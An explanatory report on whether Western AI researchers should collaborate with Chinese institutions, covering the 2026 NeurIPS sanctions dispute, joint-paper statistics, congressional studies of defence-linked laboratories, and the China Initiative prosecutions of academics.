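# Should Western AI researchers work with Chinese institutions? Research security and open science

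## What is the dispute about, and how much do US and Chinese AI researchers work together?

The United States and China produce far more artificial intelligence research than any other country, and their researchers have long worked together. They write joint papers, review one another's submissions, study in the same doctoral programmes and build on the same published models. Governments, especially the US government, increasingly treat these ties as a way for military and commercial knowledge to leak out. Many scientists and universities argue that cutting the ties drives away talent and leaves the West ignorant of Chinese work.

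The dispute is about conflicts between *open science* and *research security*. Open science means publishing methods and results and working with colleagues in any country. Research security means preventing foreign governments from stealing, misusing or steering research. Most American universities support both and usually don't have to choose between them, but the two can conflict in particular cases, such as a visiting student, a shared dataset or a manuscript from a company that the US government has sanctioned.

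### The NeurIPS affair of March 2026

A case of the last sort upset much of the field in the spring of 2026. NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems) is among the most prestigious meetings in AI, and a paper there can make a young researcher's career. The American non-profit foundation that runs it has to obey US law. On 23 March the foundation released the handbook for its December 2026 meeting in Sydney. It wrote that it could not provide "services", including peer review and publication, to people representing sanctioned organisations. This was the first time NeurIPS had explicitly tied submissions to US sanctions, according to Caixin's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026).

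The handbook linked to a US Treasury search tool to show which organisations it meant, and that link caused most of the trouble. Washington keeps several *restricted-party lists* of organisations with which it limits or bans dealings, and their legal effects differ greatly. Americans may do almost no business with anyone on the Treasury's list of Specially Designated Nationals (SDN). The Commerce Department's *Entity List* names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive controlled US goods and technology, but it doesn't ban Americans from reading their papers. The Pentagon keeps a *Section 1286 list* of foreign research institutions that it links to improper technology transfer. The Treasury also lists companies that it ties to the Chinese military, but restricts only trade in their securities. Anyone who typed a company's name into the Treasury tool could get a hit from this last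 list and mistake it for a full ban.

Huawei, SenseTime, Megvii and CloudWalk seemed to be barred, and The Wire China reported that the clause appeared to cover their collaborators too. The Star's *China tech groups call for boycott of top AI conference* (2026) also listed two leading universities, Harbin Institute of Technology and Beihang, among the Chinese institutions under some form of US sanction. Their position was less clear. Both are on the Entity List, which the Treasury does not maintain, but the handbook's wording was "sanctions and trade restrictions", and a cautious author at either university could reasonably have concluded that submitting was pointless. Wang (2026), in *中国学术界的这次集体发声意义深远*, put the number of barred Chinese organisations above 800, while The Wire China reported dozens.

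The China Computer Federation (CCF), the country's main society for computer scientists, responded on 25 March by calling on Chinese researchers to stop reviewing for NeurIPS and submitting to it. According to Huanqiu's *中国科协、中国计算机学会发布声明!* (2026), the federation also threatened to remove NeurIPS from its catalogue of recommended conferences, which Chinese universities use in decisions about promotion. Two days later the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), the largest professional body for Chinese scientists and engineers, announced in its *Statement* (2026) that it was no longer taking applications for funds to attend the meeting and was redirecting the budget to other conferences. It also said it would no longer accept NeurIPS 2026 papers as representative achievements in applications for its projects, though it would still recognise their influence if Chinese learned societies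 had evaluated them.

Some of the anger came from outside China. Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist in Singapore with no tie to any listed institution, publicly refused to review papers, according to The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* (2026).

On 27 March, the day of CAST's statement, the foundation backed down. NeurIPS (2026) explained that the linked tool covered "a significantly broader set of restrictions" than the law requires it to follow, blamed a miscommunication with its lawyers, and apologised. It replaced the link with one to the SDN list, so Huawei and the others could submit again.

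The foundation still has to comply with sanctions, though, and researchers at institutions on the SDN list remain excluded. Wang recalled an accusation that NeurIPS had turned away already accepted papers by Russian scholars in 2025 because of their affiliations. Yasser Roudi, an Iranian-born professor at King's College London, asked in The Transmitter whether the organisers had ever sought a waiver from the Treasury. The Treasury has given way before. In 2004 it reversed a ruling that would have required journals to get permission before editing papers from embargoed countries, which let the engineering society IEEE's journals keep reviewing Iranian and Cuban work. In 2019 IEEE restricted Huawei researchers, then backed down after Chinese protests.

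The apology did less to settle the dispute in China than the foundation had hoped. The Wire China found that CAST kept its position afterwards. A scientist who had overseen reviews for NeurIPS as an area chair told the magazine that many colleagues had decided not to submit, because they feared a NeurIPS paper would look "politically incorrect" and hurt their careers. National scientific bodies also approached the organisers of Chinese AI conferences about making their events more competitive.

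It is unclear how much such pressure changes behaviour. CCF had downgraded another conference, IJCAI, from its A grade to its B grade. Leiphone's *IJCAI 2026 复盘局* (2026) reported that Chinese researchers still sent it more than 4,000 papers, over 60 percent of the total, and concluded that CCF's ratings may matter less than people assume. That inference holds only if the researchers knew of the downgrade when they submitted, and a lower grade carries less political weight than a call to boycott. The NeurIPS programme, at least, looks welcoming to Chinese researchers. NetEase's *NeurIPS 2026 首度跨三洲办会！刘铁岩成国内高校院所特邀演讲第一人* (2026) identified Tie-Yan Liu, who heads a research institute in Beijing, as the first scholar employed at a mainland Chinese university or institute to give an invited talk at the main venue. But one speaker is weak evidence of how thousands of researchers responded to the boycott,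 and a count of the 2026 papers by country would measure its effect more directly.

### The fundamental research exclusion

Sanctions on a few named organisations are the harshest US legal limits on joint research, but also the least typical. Most joint work between professors falls under export controls, where a broad exception called the *fundamental research exclusion* protects it. Under this rule, basic and applied research meant for open publication is generally free of export controls. US law treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country, so without the exclusion, a professor in California might need a licence to explain a method to her own Chinese doctoral student.

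The rule came out of an earlier scare over Soviet access to American science. In the early 1980s, Reagan administration officials believed that the Soviet Union was collecting American research, and in 1982 pressure from the Pentagon led authors to withdraw about a hundred papers from an optics conference in San Diego. That same year, a National Academy of Sciences panel led by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, found that the Soviets were acquiring a great deal of Western technology, but that very little of it came through universities and open scientific exchange. Reagan adopted the panel's reasoning in 1985 in National Security Decision Directive 189. Under the directive, the products of fundamental research stay unrestricted as far as possible, and where security requires control, the government uses classification. Research is therefore open unless officials decide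 in advance that it is secret. The George W. Bush administration reaffirmed the policy in 2001, weeks after the September 11 attacks.

The exclusion covers only results that researchers are free to publish, so a professor who gives a sponsor a veto over publication loses it. It does not cover equipment, so shipping an advanced chip to a listed Chinese university requires a licence no matter how open the research is. It also does not cover a company's proprietary code that someone brings into the project. The exclusion is part of export control law, so NeurIPS could not have cited it in answer to a question about Treasury sanctions.

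Pressure to narrow the exclusion has come mostly from Congress. The House Select Committee on China has argued that it lets American researchers work with institutions close to the Chinese military so long as everyone intends to publish. The complaint that the world has changed since 1985 has some merit. Soviet scientists did not write thousands of papers a year with American colleagues, as Chinese scientists do now, and in AI a published method can become a working product within weeks.

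Defenders reply that anyone can read a published paper, including the Chinese military, so removing a Chinese co-author keeps nothing secret. The critics' best answer is that co-authors see the work months early and pick up *tacit knowledge*, the unwritten know-how that people learn by working together. The case for narrowing the exclusion therefore depends heavily on how much of value passes this way, and through how many collaborations.

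### How many joint papers are there?

In this field, a *US–China co-authored paper* lists at least one US and one Chinese institution among its authors' affiliations, whatever the authors' nationalities. The term therefore covers a paper by an American at Tsinghua University in Beijing and a researcher at MIT, but not one by two Chinese citizens at Stanford and Berkeley.

China was by far the leading collaborator of the United States on AI articles, and the United States was China's leading collaborator, according to the Country Activity Tracker. The tracker comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory, a data project of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Joint papers rose by about 3 percent from 2020 to 2021. Stanford University's AI Index, a yearly statistical report, put the 2021 total at 9,660, well ahead of any other pair of countries. The Index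 took its publication data from CSET, so the two results are largely not independent.

WIRED reviewed more than 5,000 papers from the 2025 NeurIPS conference and found that about 3 percent involved collaboration between US and Chinese institutions, according to The Deep View's *Chinese open-source AI draws U.S. demand* (2026). NeurIPS (2025) accepted 5,290 papers that year, so that is roughly 150 papers.

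Other studies report a decline. Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney analysed 1.4 million publications over 25 years from the Web of Science, a commercial index of journals and conferences. She told The Wire China that the joint US–China share had fallen in recent years and that collaboration in AI peaked in 2019. The decline is clearer across all the sciences. Japanese government analysts, whose work ETO discussed, found that the number of joint US–China papers fell by 5 percent in 2021, the first drop in 28 years, while international collaboration overall grew by 7 percent. The Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank that favours restraint in foreign policy, has since reported a 20 percent fall across all sciences.

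"Largest pair of partners", "about 3 percent" and "declining" can all be true of US-Chinese collaboration in AI research, but people on each side of the policy argument tend to pick the description they like.

The figure of 9,660 papers covers everything the database classes as AI in a year, from top conferences to obscure journals, while the 150 papers come from a single selective conference. Neither figure can therefore be used in place of the other.

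The US and China can be the largest pair of collaborating countries and still account for a small share of all papers, because most papers have authors from only one country. The share also depends on the denominator. If American institutions appeared on 2,000 of the 5,290 NeurIPS papers, 150 joint papers would be just under 3 percent of the conference but 7.5 percent of the American papers. The second figure is the better guide to what American researchers would lose if joint work stopped.

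The number of joint US-Chinese AI papers can rise even as their share of the field falls. If joint papers grow by 3 percent in a year when the field grows by 20 percent, their share drops by about 14 percent, so reports of growth and of decline can both be accurate. Something like this has been happening. ETO noted that joint work was growing more slowly than before while AI research as a whole was growing fast, and much of that growth is Chinese. At the Association for Computing Machinery, a large New York publisher of computer science, articles with a corresponding author in China made up 40 percent of the 40,000 published in 2025. Praas, Spanz and colleagues (2025) traced the authors' institutions for every paper accepted at NeurIPS that year. They found, in an analysis that The Wire China cited, that China had overtaken the United States in papers and Tsinghua had replaced Google as the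 top contributor. Chinese researchers today have many more able colleagues at home than in 2010, so the joint share would probably have fallen even if relations between the governments had stayed warm.

Zhang found that AI collaboration peaked in 2019, but ETO found that it was still rising in 2021. Both findings could be true if the number of joint papers dipped in 2020 and only partly recovered, or if Zhang's peak refers to their share of all papers rather than their number. The difference could also come from the databases, since ETO's tracker combines several sources and ETO warned that its data may not match the data behind the Japanese study. ETO's comparison stops at 2021, so it is not evidence against a later decline. The evidence suggests that there are many joint papers, but that they make up a small and probably shrinking part of the field.

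Affiliations also make collaboration harder to count. Some authors hold posts in both countries, and a paper written by one such person alone can count as international collaboration. Microsoft has run a large laboratory in Beijing for more than two decades. If its researchers write a paper with colleagues at Tsinghua, the paper is Chinese when classified by the laboratory's address but joint when classified by the company's headquarters. NetEase's claim about the first mainland speaker depends on the same choice. Lidong Zhou gave an invited talk at NeurIPS in 2024 as head of Microsoft's Asian laboratory, and NetEase left him out because his employer was foreign.

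Researchers perceive less collaboration than any of the counts show. Mengye Ren, a computer scientist at New York University who was communications chair of NeurIPS in 2025, told The Wire China that he saw "very few, if any" collaborations between the two countries. He attributed this to a *chilling effect*, the avoidance of lawful work for fear of investigation or punishment. Others interviewed by the magazine cited visas and the legacy of the China Initiative, a Justice Department programme against economic espionage that ran from 2018 to 2022. Ren's impression is compatible with WIRED's count of 3 percent of papers, because at that rate many active researchers would know nobody with a Chinese co-author.

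Co-authorship counts also miss researchers' use of models from the other country. In the same set of NeurIPS papers, WIRED found that Meta's Llama models were a key element in more than 100 papers from Chinese institutions, and that Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, played a part in more than 60 papers by US authors. Both companies had released these models for anyone to download. Researchers can build on them without contacting the developer, so a rule against joint papers would not stop this kind of exchange.

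### Are joint papers better?

Although the share is small, it could matter a good deal if the joint papers are unusually good. The main evidence comes from *China and the US produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together*, by Bedoor AlShebli, Shahan Ali Memon, Evans and Rahwan. They used data on over 350,000 AI scientists and 5 million papers and found that the two countries had led the field since 2000 in impact, novelty, productivity and workforce. Collaborations between them had grown but were still relatively rare. Throughout the period, the joint papers had more impact than papers that either country produced without the other.

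Joint papers may be cited more because stronger authors are more likely to write them. Suppose that strong authors average 30 citations a paper and ordinary authors 10, whoever their partners are. Suppose too that strong authors write 60 percent of the joint papers but only 20 percent of the domestic ones, because they travel more and get more invitations. The joint papers will then average 22 citations and the domestic papers 14, a premium of 57 percent, even though working together has contributed nothing.

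AlShebli and her colleagues tried to address this problem by matching each joint paper with domestic papers that resembled it on recorded characteristics. Matching removes recorded differences but not unrecorded ones, some of which look important here. An exceptional idea may help a scientist find a foreign partner. Joint papers also have a home audience in two countries. If researchers tend to cite people they know in their own country, a joint paper will collect citations from both Chinese and American researchers without being any better than the domestic papers it is matched with.

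Selection could explain some of the advantage, perhaps much of it. It is unlikely to explain all of it, because the advantage remained after matching and persisted through two decades in which the Chinese side of the field changed greatly. A stricter test would follow the same scientists over time and compare their joint papers with their domestic ones. An even better test would examine what partners published after their collaborations ended for reasons unrelated to the quality of the work.

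## Does joint research give China secrets or military advantage?

Joint papers may be better than domestic ones, but a government might still reasonably give them up if they helped the Chinese military enough. Whether they do depends on how knowledge reaches China. Some is published in joint papers, and some is tacit knowledge that visitors pick up in the laboratory. American professors may take Chinese money or posts without telling their employers. Chinese institutions recruit people who trained in the United States, and employees steal files. A ban on joint research would stop some of these transfers but have little effect on others.

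### Theft without an academic partner

The best-documented recent theft of AI secrets took place inside Google and involved no university collaboration. Linwei Ding, a software engineer there, uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential files to a personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023, according to the trial evidence described in China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). While at Google, he negotiated to become chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and founded another. Prosecutors said he told investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. He also applied to a talent programme sponsored by the Shanghai city government, and wrote that he planned to help China reach internationally competitive computing power.

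In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions and upheld the rest. He called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, and ruled that the evidence did not prove that Ding had intentionally colluded with the Chinese government. On 1 September the judge sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, as Miller (2026) reported in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. Ding is appealing. In October the State Department sanctioned his company, the Beijing start-up investor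 MiraclePlus and three entities connected with MiraclePlus.

A ban on academic collaboration would not have stopped Ding, because he had access to the files through his job. Tighter controls inside Google might have stopped him. The outcome also makes the case weaker evidence of a Chinese state operation than the January verdict suggested. The talent application still shows that a thief can hope for a reward from a Chinese local government even if no official has asked him to steal anything.

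### Visits, second jobs and recruitment

Universities can transfer tacit knowledge by training researchers. *Fox in the Henhouse*, a September 2025 report by the House Select Committee on China about Pentagon-funded research, gives the clearest example. A Duke University professor who studies how airflow bends and shakes aircraft structures trained two researchers from Northwestern Polytechnical University, one of seven Chinese universities with especially close military ties. One visited in 2013 and the other studied under him from 2009 to 2015. Both now teach at Northwestern Polytechnical and have worked on defence projects, some with "XXX" in their titles, a common Chinese way of masking classified work. By about 2019, the professor was running a joint laboratory with the university.

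The committee concluded that American know-how had "likely" gone to China's military. Its evidence shows who taught whom and what the students did next, but not that a particular technique ended up in a particular weapon. Still, one would expect tacit knowledge to spread through teaching and the students' later work. A ban on partnerships with that university would have prevented the joint laboratory, but it would not have kept out a student who applied to Duke directly unless the government also changed its visa rules.

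Second jobs at Chinese institutions are a different problem. The committee described a scientist at the Carnegie Institution in Washington who from 2011 held a nine-year post at an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences while working on research funded by the Pentagon and the Energy Department. Chinese news articles later claimed that his team's work on metallic nitrogen would lead to a new generation of nuclear weapons. The claim was probably exaggerated, because metallic nitrogen would store chemical energy, not nuclear energy, but he still had a conflict of interest. A ban on joint papers is a poor remedy for such conflicts, because a professor can take a Chinese salary without publishing with the institution that pays it. Disclosure rules address the problem more directly, and the Justice Department's prosecutions of academics under the China Initiative were mostly over disclosure.

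Recruitment is even harder to stop. *Are Research Security Policies in the US Working?* (Stoff, Sava and Eads, 2026) describes a postdoctoral researcher who worked on explosives and related compounds at the University of Idaho from 2011 to 2018. The Beijing Institute of Technology then hired him through a talent programme, and his faculty profile there mentions a classified project. He would have taken the same knowledge home even if his former colleagues had been barred from writing more papers with him.

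### How the investigators counted

The case for restriction rests on large counts of joint papers as well as on individual stories. In *Fox in the Henhouse*, the House Select Committee on China reported finding about 1,400 papers from June 2023 to June 2025 that acknowledged Pentagon support and had a Chinese partner. The papers were linked to more than 300 grants, and just over half involved what the committee calls China's defence research and industrial base. In *Containment Breach*, a companion report on the Energy Department, the committee found about 4,350 papers from the same two years, about 2,200 of which had partners in that base.

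These proportions depend on a broad definition. The committee's "base" includes the armed forces, the weapons conglomerates, the seven universities and every other university that China's defence-industry agency, SASTIND, helps to administer. Stoff and colleagues count at least 58 civilian universities in that last group. They include Shanghai Jiao Tong and Sun Yat-sen, large institutions where many people do work unrelated to weapons. A paper with a Shanghai Jiao Tong author therefore counts as defence-linked whatever that author works on.

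Later accounts also give different figures from the report's. The report gives "over 700" papers with defence-linked partners, while the House Select Committee on China's press release, *New Investigative Report Uncovers Billions in Taxpayer Money* (2025), gives about 800 and adds a funding total of $2.5 billion. An Associated Press story carried by Marine Corps Times attached that sum to some 700 grants, more than twice the "over 300" in the report. *Chairman Moolenaar's Opening Statement* later attributed about 2,400 papers to the same report. The committee may have kept counting after the report was published, but anyone quoting these figures should still check them against the report.

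One of the committee's AI examples illustrates the difficulty of getting from a count to a harm. Researchers at the University of Texas, Arizona State, Shanghai Jiao Tong and Beihang wrote a 2025 paper on Markov decision processes, with money from the Navy, the Army and NASA. The Navy's grant was for planning the missions of swarms of autonomous machines that can withstand attack. The committee stressed that the mathematics applies to autonomous weapons and electronic warfare, which is true, but it applies to warehouse robots as well. Markov decision processes are a standard way to model a series of choices with uncertain results. They date from the 1950s and students meet them in introductory AI courses. What would matter is whether the Beihang authors learned something about the Navy's plans that isn't in the paper, and the committee did not report that they had. (It did raise a separate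 legal question, whether the NASA money broke a law against bilateral work with China.)

Stoff and his co-authors, writing for the non-profit Center for Research Security and Integrity, avoided the problem of the broad definition by counting laboratories instead of universities. They began with more than 200 Chinese laboratories known or suspected to do defence work, collected the English names each one uses, and searched the publication database Dimensions for papers from January 2019 to July 2025. They kept papers with an American co-author, dropped those with more than 15 authors, and checked whether China officially designates each laboratory as a defence laboratory. That left 1,793 papers with 45 laboratories, and 313 of those papers credited US federal funding.

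This is the strongest of the studies, and its central finding is hard to dismiss because some of the partners are plainly weapons organisations. One is an institute that models nuclear weapons, and another is a welding laboratory run jointly with China's main missile builder. The study also found that the number of such papers fell only modestly in 2024, after years of official warnings, although papers can appear long after the research was done.

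Still, the count is less certain for its largest entry, a powder metallurgy laboratory at Central South University that accounts for 285 of the papers and 80 of the 313 federally funded ones. Stoff and colleagues conceded that China does not appear to acknowledge it publicly as a defence laboratory, and that its official name does not contain the words "national defence", although the House committee wrote that it does. Stoff and colleagues had good grounds for suspicion, since a 2019 archived version of the laboratory's website mentioned supplying materials for "strategic weapons". But they used their own judgement to include it, while excluding other laboratories whose designation they could not confirm.

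A few people account for many of the 313 federally funded papers. The University of Tennessee, Knoxville, appears on 56 of them, more than any other American institution, and most of its work with these laboratories came from one senior professor and a group at Central South. Talking to a handful of professors might therefore do more to reduce the riskiest ties than a rule for everyone.

The House reports and the Stoff study are not independent of one another. Sava is the committee's senior investigator, and the committee thanked Stoff and Eads for data and software used in its report. The reports and the study all drew on Dimensions. Their findings may still be right, but because they share authorship, they also share assumptions about what counts as a risky tie.

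### The $943.5 million

The most widely repeated number from the Stoff study was its estimate of the federal money involved, $943.5 million. Bloomberg Government rounded it up in the headline of *US Funded $1 Billion in Research With Chinese Labs, Report Says* (2026). A reader could easily conclude that the United States had spent a billion dollars on joint projects with Chinese weapons laboratories, or even sent them the money.

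The total is the full value of the grants that the 313 papers acknowledge, as listed in the government's public spending database. The grants went to American researchers and institutions, and each counts in full even if the joint paper was a tiny part of what it paid for. The total therefore doesn't measure how much money went to China or how much was spent on the joint research.

Suppose a $30 million research centre supports 600 papers over its life, and one of them has a co-author at a Chinese defence laboratory. The study's method would add the whole $30 million to the total, while an equal share for each paper would be $50,000. This matters because nearly 72 percent of the total came from the National Science Foundation (NSF), and many of its grants, according to the study, were for large multi-year centres and shared national facilities, including a computing network. The NSF total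 works out at about $3.9 million for each paper that credited the agency. The equivalent figure for the National Institutes of Health is about $7.5 million, and very few papers cost close to either amount.

The analysis accounts for this problem elsewhere in its data. It excludes $247 billion in contracts to run Energy Department facilities, because including it "would be misleading", and a $69.8 million Air Force fellowship programme, because only one paper credited it. The same reasoning would have excluded much of the NSF money.

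They regard $943.5 million as an underestimate, since some papers don't name their funders and the amounts of ten grants were missing. Those gaps do lower the total, but counting whole grants raises it, and there is no reason to think the two errors cancel out. The number of papers, 313, is a much better measure of the problem than the dollar total. The same caution applies to the committee's $2.5 billion if it also adds up whole grants, as its size suggests.

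### Is a listed partner evidence of harm?

Stoff and colleagues acknowledged that publication data is "a crude measure" of collaboration. They did not assess specific technical advances or accuse any American institution of breaking the law. They also assumed that working with a Chinese defence laboratory is among the gravest risks to US security, whatever the research is about. Their study can therefore measure how often such collaboration happens, but it isn't evidence that the collaboration is dangerous.

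In their AI example, they also did not identify anything that the Chinese side could not have learned by reading. A Syracuse University professor and researchers at a radar laboratory at Xidian University wrote a paper on tracking moving targets with a recurrent neural network, supported by an $800,000 Air Force grant. The professor also held an honorary post at Xidian. The alarm about this paper is understandable, because the laboratory is a designated defence laboratory and target tracking is useful to an air force, but the type of network dates from 1997.

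The authors went further in another case, concluding that American research "is being used" to improve Chinese military radar. A University of Florida professor had worked on radar with the same laboratory, partly under an NSF grant for car radar. Their paper credited a Chinese grant for research on radar under deceptive jamming. That grant is good evidence of what the partners wanted from the work, but it doesn't show that they got it.

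The best direct evidence that China benefits is a document that the House committee attributed to the Chinese Academy of Engineering. It credits an American professor's 12-year partnership with Wuhan University of Technology with leading China to new materials for "cutting-edge defense weapons and equipment". The professor had worked on Pentagon-funded research for more than a decade. The document reads like a nomination for an honour, and people have good reason to exaggerate in nominations. But it was written for a Chinese audience and boasts of military value, which makes the general worry about giving China a military advantage credible, at least in materials science.

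It would be unfair to demand much stronger evidence than this, because a weapons laboratory won't publish an account of how it used an American colleague's advice, and investigators who work from public sources will almost never find proof. The 45 laboratories exist to serve the military, so a government can reasonably act without proof of harm in each case. That argument is much weaker for whole universities. The documented cases are also limited evidence about AI, since about a third of the 1,793 papers came from three materials laboratories.

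### Doesn't everyone get to read the paper anyway?

Stoff and colleagues argue that published papers, though anyone can read them, omit the raw data, details of technique and practical experience needed to reproduce the results. If reading papers were enough, they argue, China would not send hundreds of thousands of students abroad or run hundreds of recruitment programmes.

They are right that reading isn't enough. But their examples are students and recruits, and a ban on joint papers wouldn't affect most of them. Remote co-authors don't necessarily learn much either, because two people who exchange drafts by email share far less than two people who work at the same bench for six years. AI researchers also often release their code and models, which narrows the gap between what a co-author and a reader can learn. Much of the valuable unwritten knowledge is probably about how to build and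 run very large computing systems. That knowledge is held within companies such as Google, where Ding found his files.

Their study also gives a rough measure of how much the 45 laboratories depend on American collaborators. Papers with American co-authors made up about 3 percent of the 52,703 papers the laboratories contributed to in the period. Those papers could be unusually valuable, but the laboratories would clearly continue their work without them.

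Funders influence which questions researchers ask long before there is anything to publish, and this is a better objection to the reply that the work is published anyway. A 2019 paper on high-power microwave devices, led by a University of New Mexico professor, acknowledged about $400,000 from the US Navy as well as money from a Chinese laboratory. Two websites link that laboratory to a military unit, though Stoff and colleagues could not verify the link. Open publication does not stop a Chinese military funder from steering an American group towards the military's own problems. The remedy is a rule about who may fund the work, which is much narrower than a rule about who may co-author it. Joint papers also reveal where the Pentagon is investing, as the House committee points out, but so does the public spending database that Stoff and colleagues used to look up the grants.

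### Who sees more?

The other main defence of collaboration is that it lets Americans see what Chinese laboratories are doing, which matters more now that Chinese work is often at the frontier. Stoff and colleagues reply that nobody has demonstrated this benefit, particularly for the Pentagon. Most collaborations are informal, and the government often doesn't know they exist, so it can hardly be learning from them.

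That is a strong reply to anyone who defends joint research as a way to gather intelligence. It is weaker against the claim that American scientists learn from Chinese ones, since they can learn without reporting to an intelligence agency. The paper also holds the two sides to different standards, requiring evidence of collaboration's benefits but assuming its harms.

The charge that access isn't reciprocal is stronger. The House committee pointed out that China has restricted foreign access to its largest database of academic publications, while its own scientists read American work freely. Investigators found only two of the 45 defence laboratories using the word "defence" in any English version of their names. An American who checks a partner's affiliation in English may therefore not realise that the partner works for a defence laboratory.

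Americans still have reason to keep up their contacts in general. If China closes its databases, personal contact becomes one of the few remaining ways to find out what is going on there. Defence laboratories are the exception, because their staff are the least free to talk. The imbalance also looks smaller in AI than in hypersonics or explosives, since Chinese groups publish heavily at the leading conferences and researchers in each country build on the other's models. An American group gets something back from working with a university team on openly released models, but probably not from working with a missile builder's welding laboratory.

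## What did the China Initiative and later restrictions do to talent and exchange?

Restricting research ties also causes harm. The China Initiative is the best case for studying that harm because it ran for more than three years and brought criminal cases against professors at well-known universities. Court records show what prosecutors could prove, and publication data give some idea of how other scientists responded.

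### From espionage to paperwork

The Justice Department launched the China Initiative in November 2018, months after the Trump administration accused China of taking American technology by unfair means. The Department of Justice (2020) justified it with two figures. About 80 percent of its economic espionage prosecutions alleged conduct that would benefit the Chinese state, and around 60 percent of trade-secret cases had some link to China. The first figure is less striking than it sounds, because economic espionage covers only the theft of trade secrets for a foreign government's benefit, which is a small class of cases, and the figure counts allegations, not convictions. Even so, no other country can have had a similar share of those prosecutions.

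One of the China Initiative's original aims was to find researchers in universities whom China might co-opt. Charging such people with espionage is hard because most academic work is meant for publication, so prosecutors turned to grant paperwork. Federal agencies ask applicants to list their other posts and funding, partly to check that they have time for the project and that nobody else is already paying for it. A professor who left out a Chinese post could face charges of fraud or making false statements, even if all of the research was open.

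The Justice Department never defined a China Initiative case, so reporters had to compile their own list. Eileen Guo, Jess Aloe and Karen Hao of MIT Technology Review found 77 cases for *The US Crackdown on Chinese Economic Espionage Is a Mess* (2021). Only 19 included charges under the Economic Espionage Act, which covers ordinary theft of trade secrets as well as spying for a foreign government. Twenty-three were "research integrity" cases, mostly against academics accused of not disclosing Chinese ties. Cases of this kind made up about half of the new ones in 2020. The rest ranged from hacking to illegal exports.

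Nearly 90 percent of the defendants in the database were of Chinese heritage, which critics took as evidence of racial profiling. The American Institute of Physics reported that the department denied choosing targets by ethnicity and argued that lying about sources of support is a crime against the integrity of research. The percentage can't settle the matter, because a programme aimed at China would mostly catch people with ties to China even if investigators were fair. A better test would compare how investigators treated people of different backgrounds who had hidden similar ties.

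Rowe, writing in the William & Mary Law Review, found that almost all the professors in the cases studied had been convicted of some crime, but none had been charged with economic espionage. Other counts are less favourable to the Justice Department. In a November 2020 report, two years into the programme, the Trump administration conceded that prosecutors had won convictions in only three cases involving academics, according to the American Society for Biochemistry and Molecular Biology.

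### Four professors

FBI agents arrested Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at MIT, in January 2021. *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022) reports that his laboratory closed and his research group dispersed. Prosecutors dropped every charge a year after his arrest. *Statement from U.S. Attorney Rachael S. Rollins* explains that they had learned more about whether Chen's alleged omissions mattered to the grant review, and could no longer meet their burden of proof.

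Anming Hu, a nanotechnologist at the University of Tennessee, went to trial on charges that he defrauded NASA by hiding his work for a Chinese university. The jury deadlocked in June 2021, and in September, while the government was preparing to try him again, the judge acquitted him. According to *Judge Acquits Nanotechnologist as Pressure Mounts on DOJ China Initiative* (Thomas, 2021), the judge found the evidence of malign intent unconvincing. Two years after Hu's arrest, the university reinstated him to his tenured post and gave him $300,000 to restart his research, Fox News reported.

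The case of Feng Tao, a chemist at the University of Kansas, began with a quarrel over authorship. A visiting scholar demanded $300,000 from him and threatened to report him to the FBI as a "tech spy", according to the Tenth Circuit's *United States of America v. Feng Tao* (2024). When he ignored her, she did so. The FBI found no espionage, but it found that he may have accepted a second full-time professorship at Fuzhou University without telling Kansas.

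Prosecutors brought ten charges against Tao and dropped two before trial. The jury acquitted him on four and convicted him on four, and the trial judge then threw out three of the convictions. The remaining conviction concerned a form he had filed with his own university in September 2018. In July 2024 the Tenth Circuit reversed that conviction, over a dissent. Under the law in question, a false statement is a crime only if it is *material*, meaning capable of influencing an official decision. Both federal agencies had already awarded their grants when Tao filed the form, and no new application was pending, so they had no decision for it to influence. By the time of the reversal he had been out of his laboratory for five years, and Times Higher Education's *Kansas chemist gets final acquittal in China ties case* (2024) reported that he was asking for his job back.

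Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist who isn't of Chinese descent, was the Justice Department's clearest success in prosecuting an academic. In December 2021 a jury convicted him of lying to investigators about his part in a Chinese talent programme and of tax offences over money a Chinese university paid him. His punishment included two days in prison, six months of house arrest and a $50,000 fine. In April 2025 he moved to Shenzhen, where he now runs a state-funded institute for brain-computer interfaces, according to a Reuters investigation carried by Malay Mail (2026). The institute has its own chip-making equipment and access to a facility with 2,000 primate cages, neither of which he had at Harvard.

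Hiding a foreign job can be harmful, despite the acquittals. The appeal judges assumed that Tao's statement was false and ruled only on whether it was material. An agency has good reason to want to know whether a grant holder has promised five years of full-time work to someone else, but it can suspend the grant or demand a correction without treating the professor as a criminal. Lieber's case suggests that even a successful prosecution may do little for security. He had received more than $8 million in Pentagon funding since 2009, and his conviction did not stop him from taking his expertise to Shenzhen. It may have made the move more attractive, though the equipment there would have tempted him anyway.

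### The end of the programme and the attempts to revive it

Matthew Olsen, the assistant attorney general for national security, ended the China Initiative on 23 February 2022. He defended the Justice Department's motives in *Countering Nation-State Threats* (Olsen, 2022) and described China's espionage and cyber-theft as a threat that "stands apart". But he objected to grouping the cases under one country's name, which he said had created a "harmful perception" that prosecutors applied a lower standard to people with ties to China. He also acknowledged scientists' complaints that the grant cases had created a chilling atmosphere.

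The change went slightly beyond the name. Olsen's division would supervise academic cases and weigh evidence of intent, materiality and a link to national security before deciding whether to prosecute. It would also give scientists credit for voluntarily correcting past omissions. By then the case against Hu had failed on intent and the one against Chen on materiality. Yet Olsen said he stood behind the pending cases, as Michigan Public (2022) reported, and Tao went on trial the following month.

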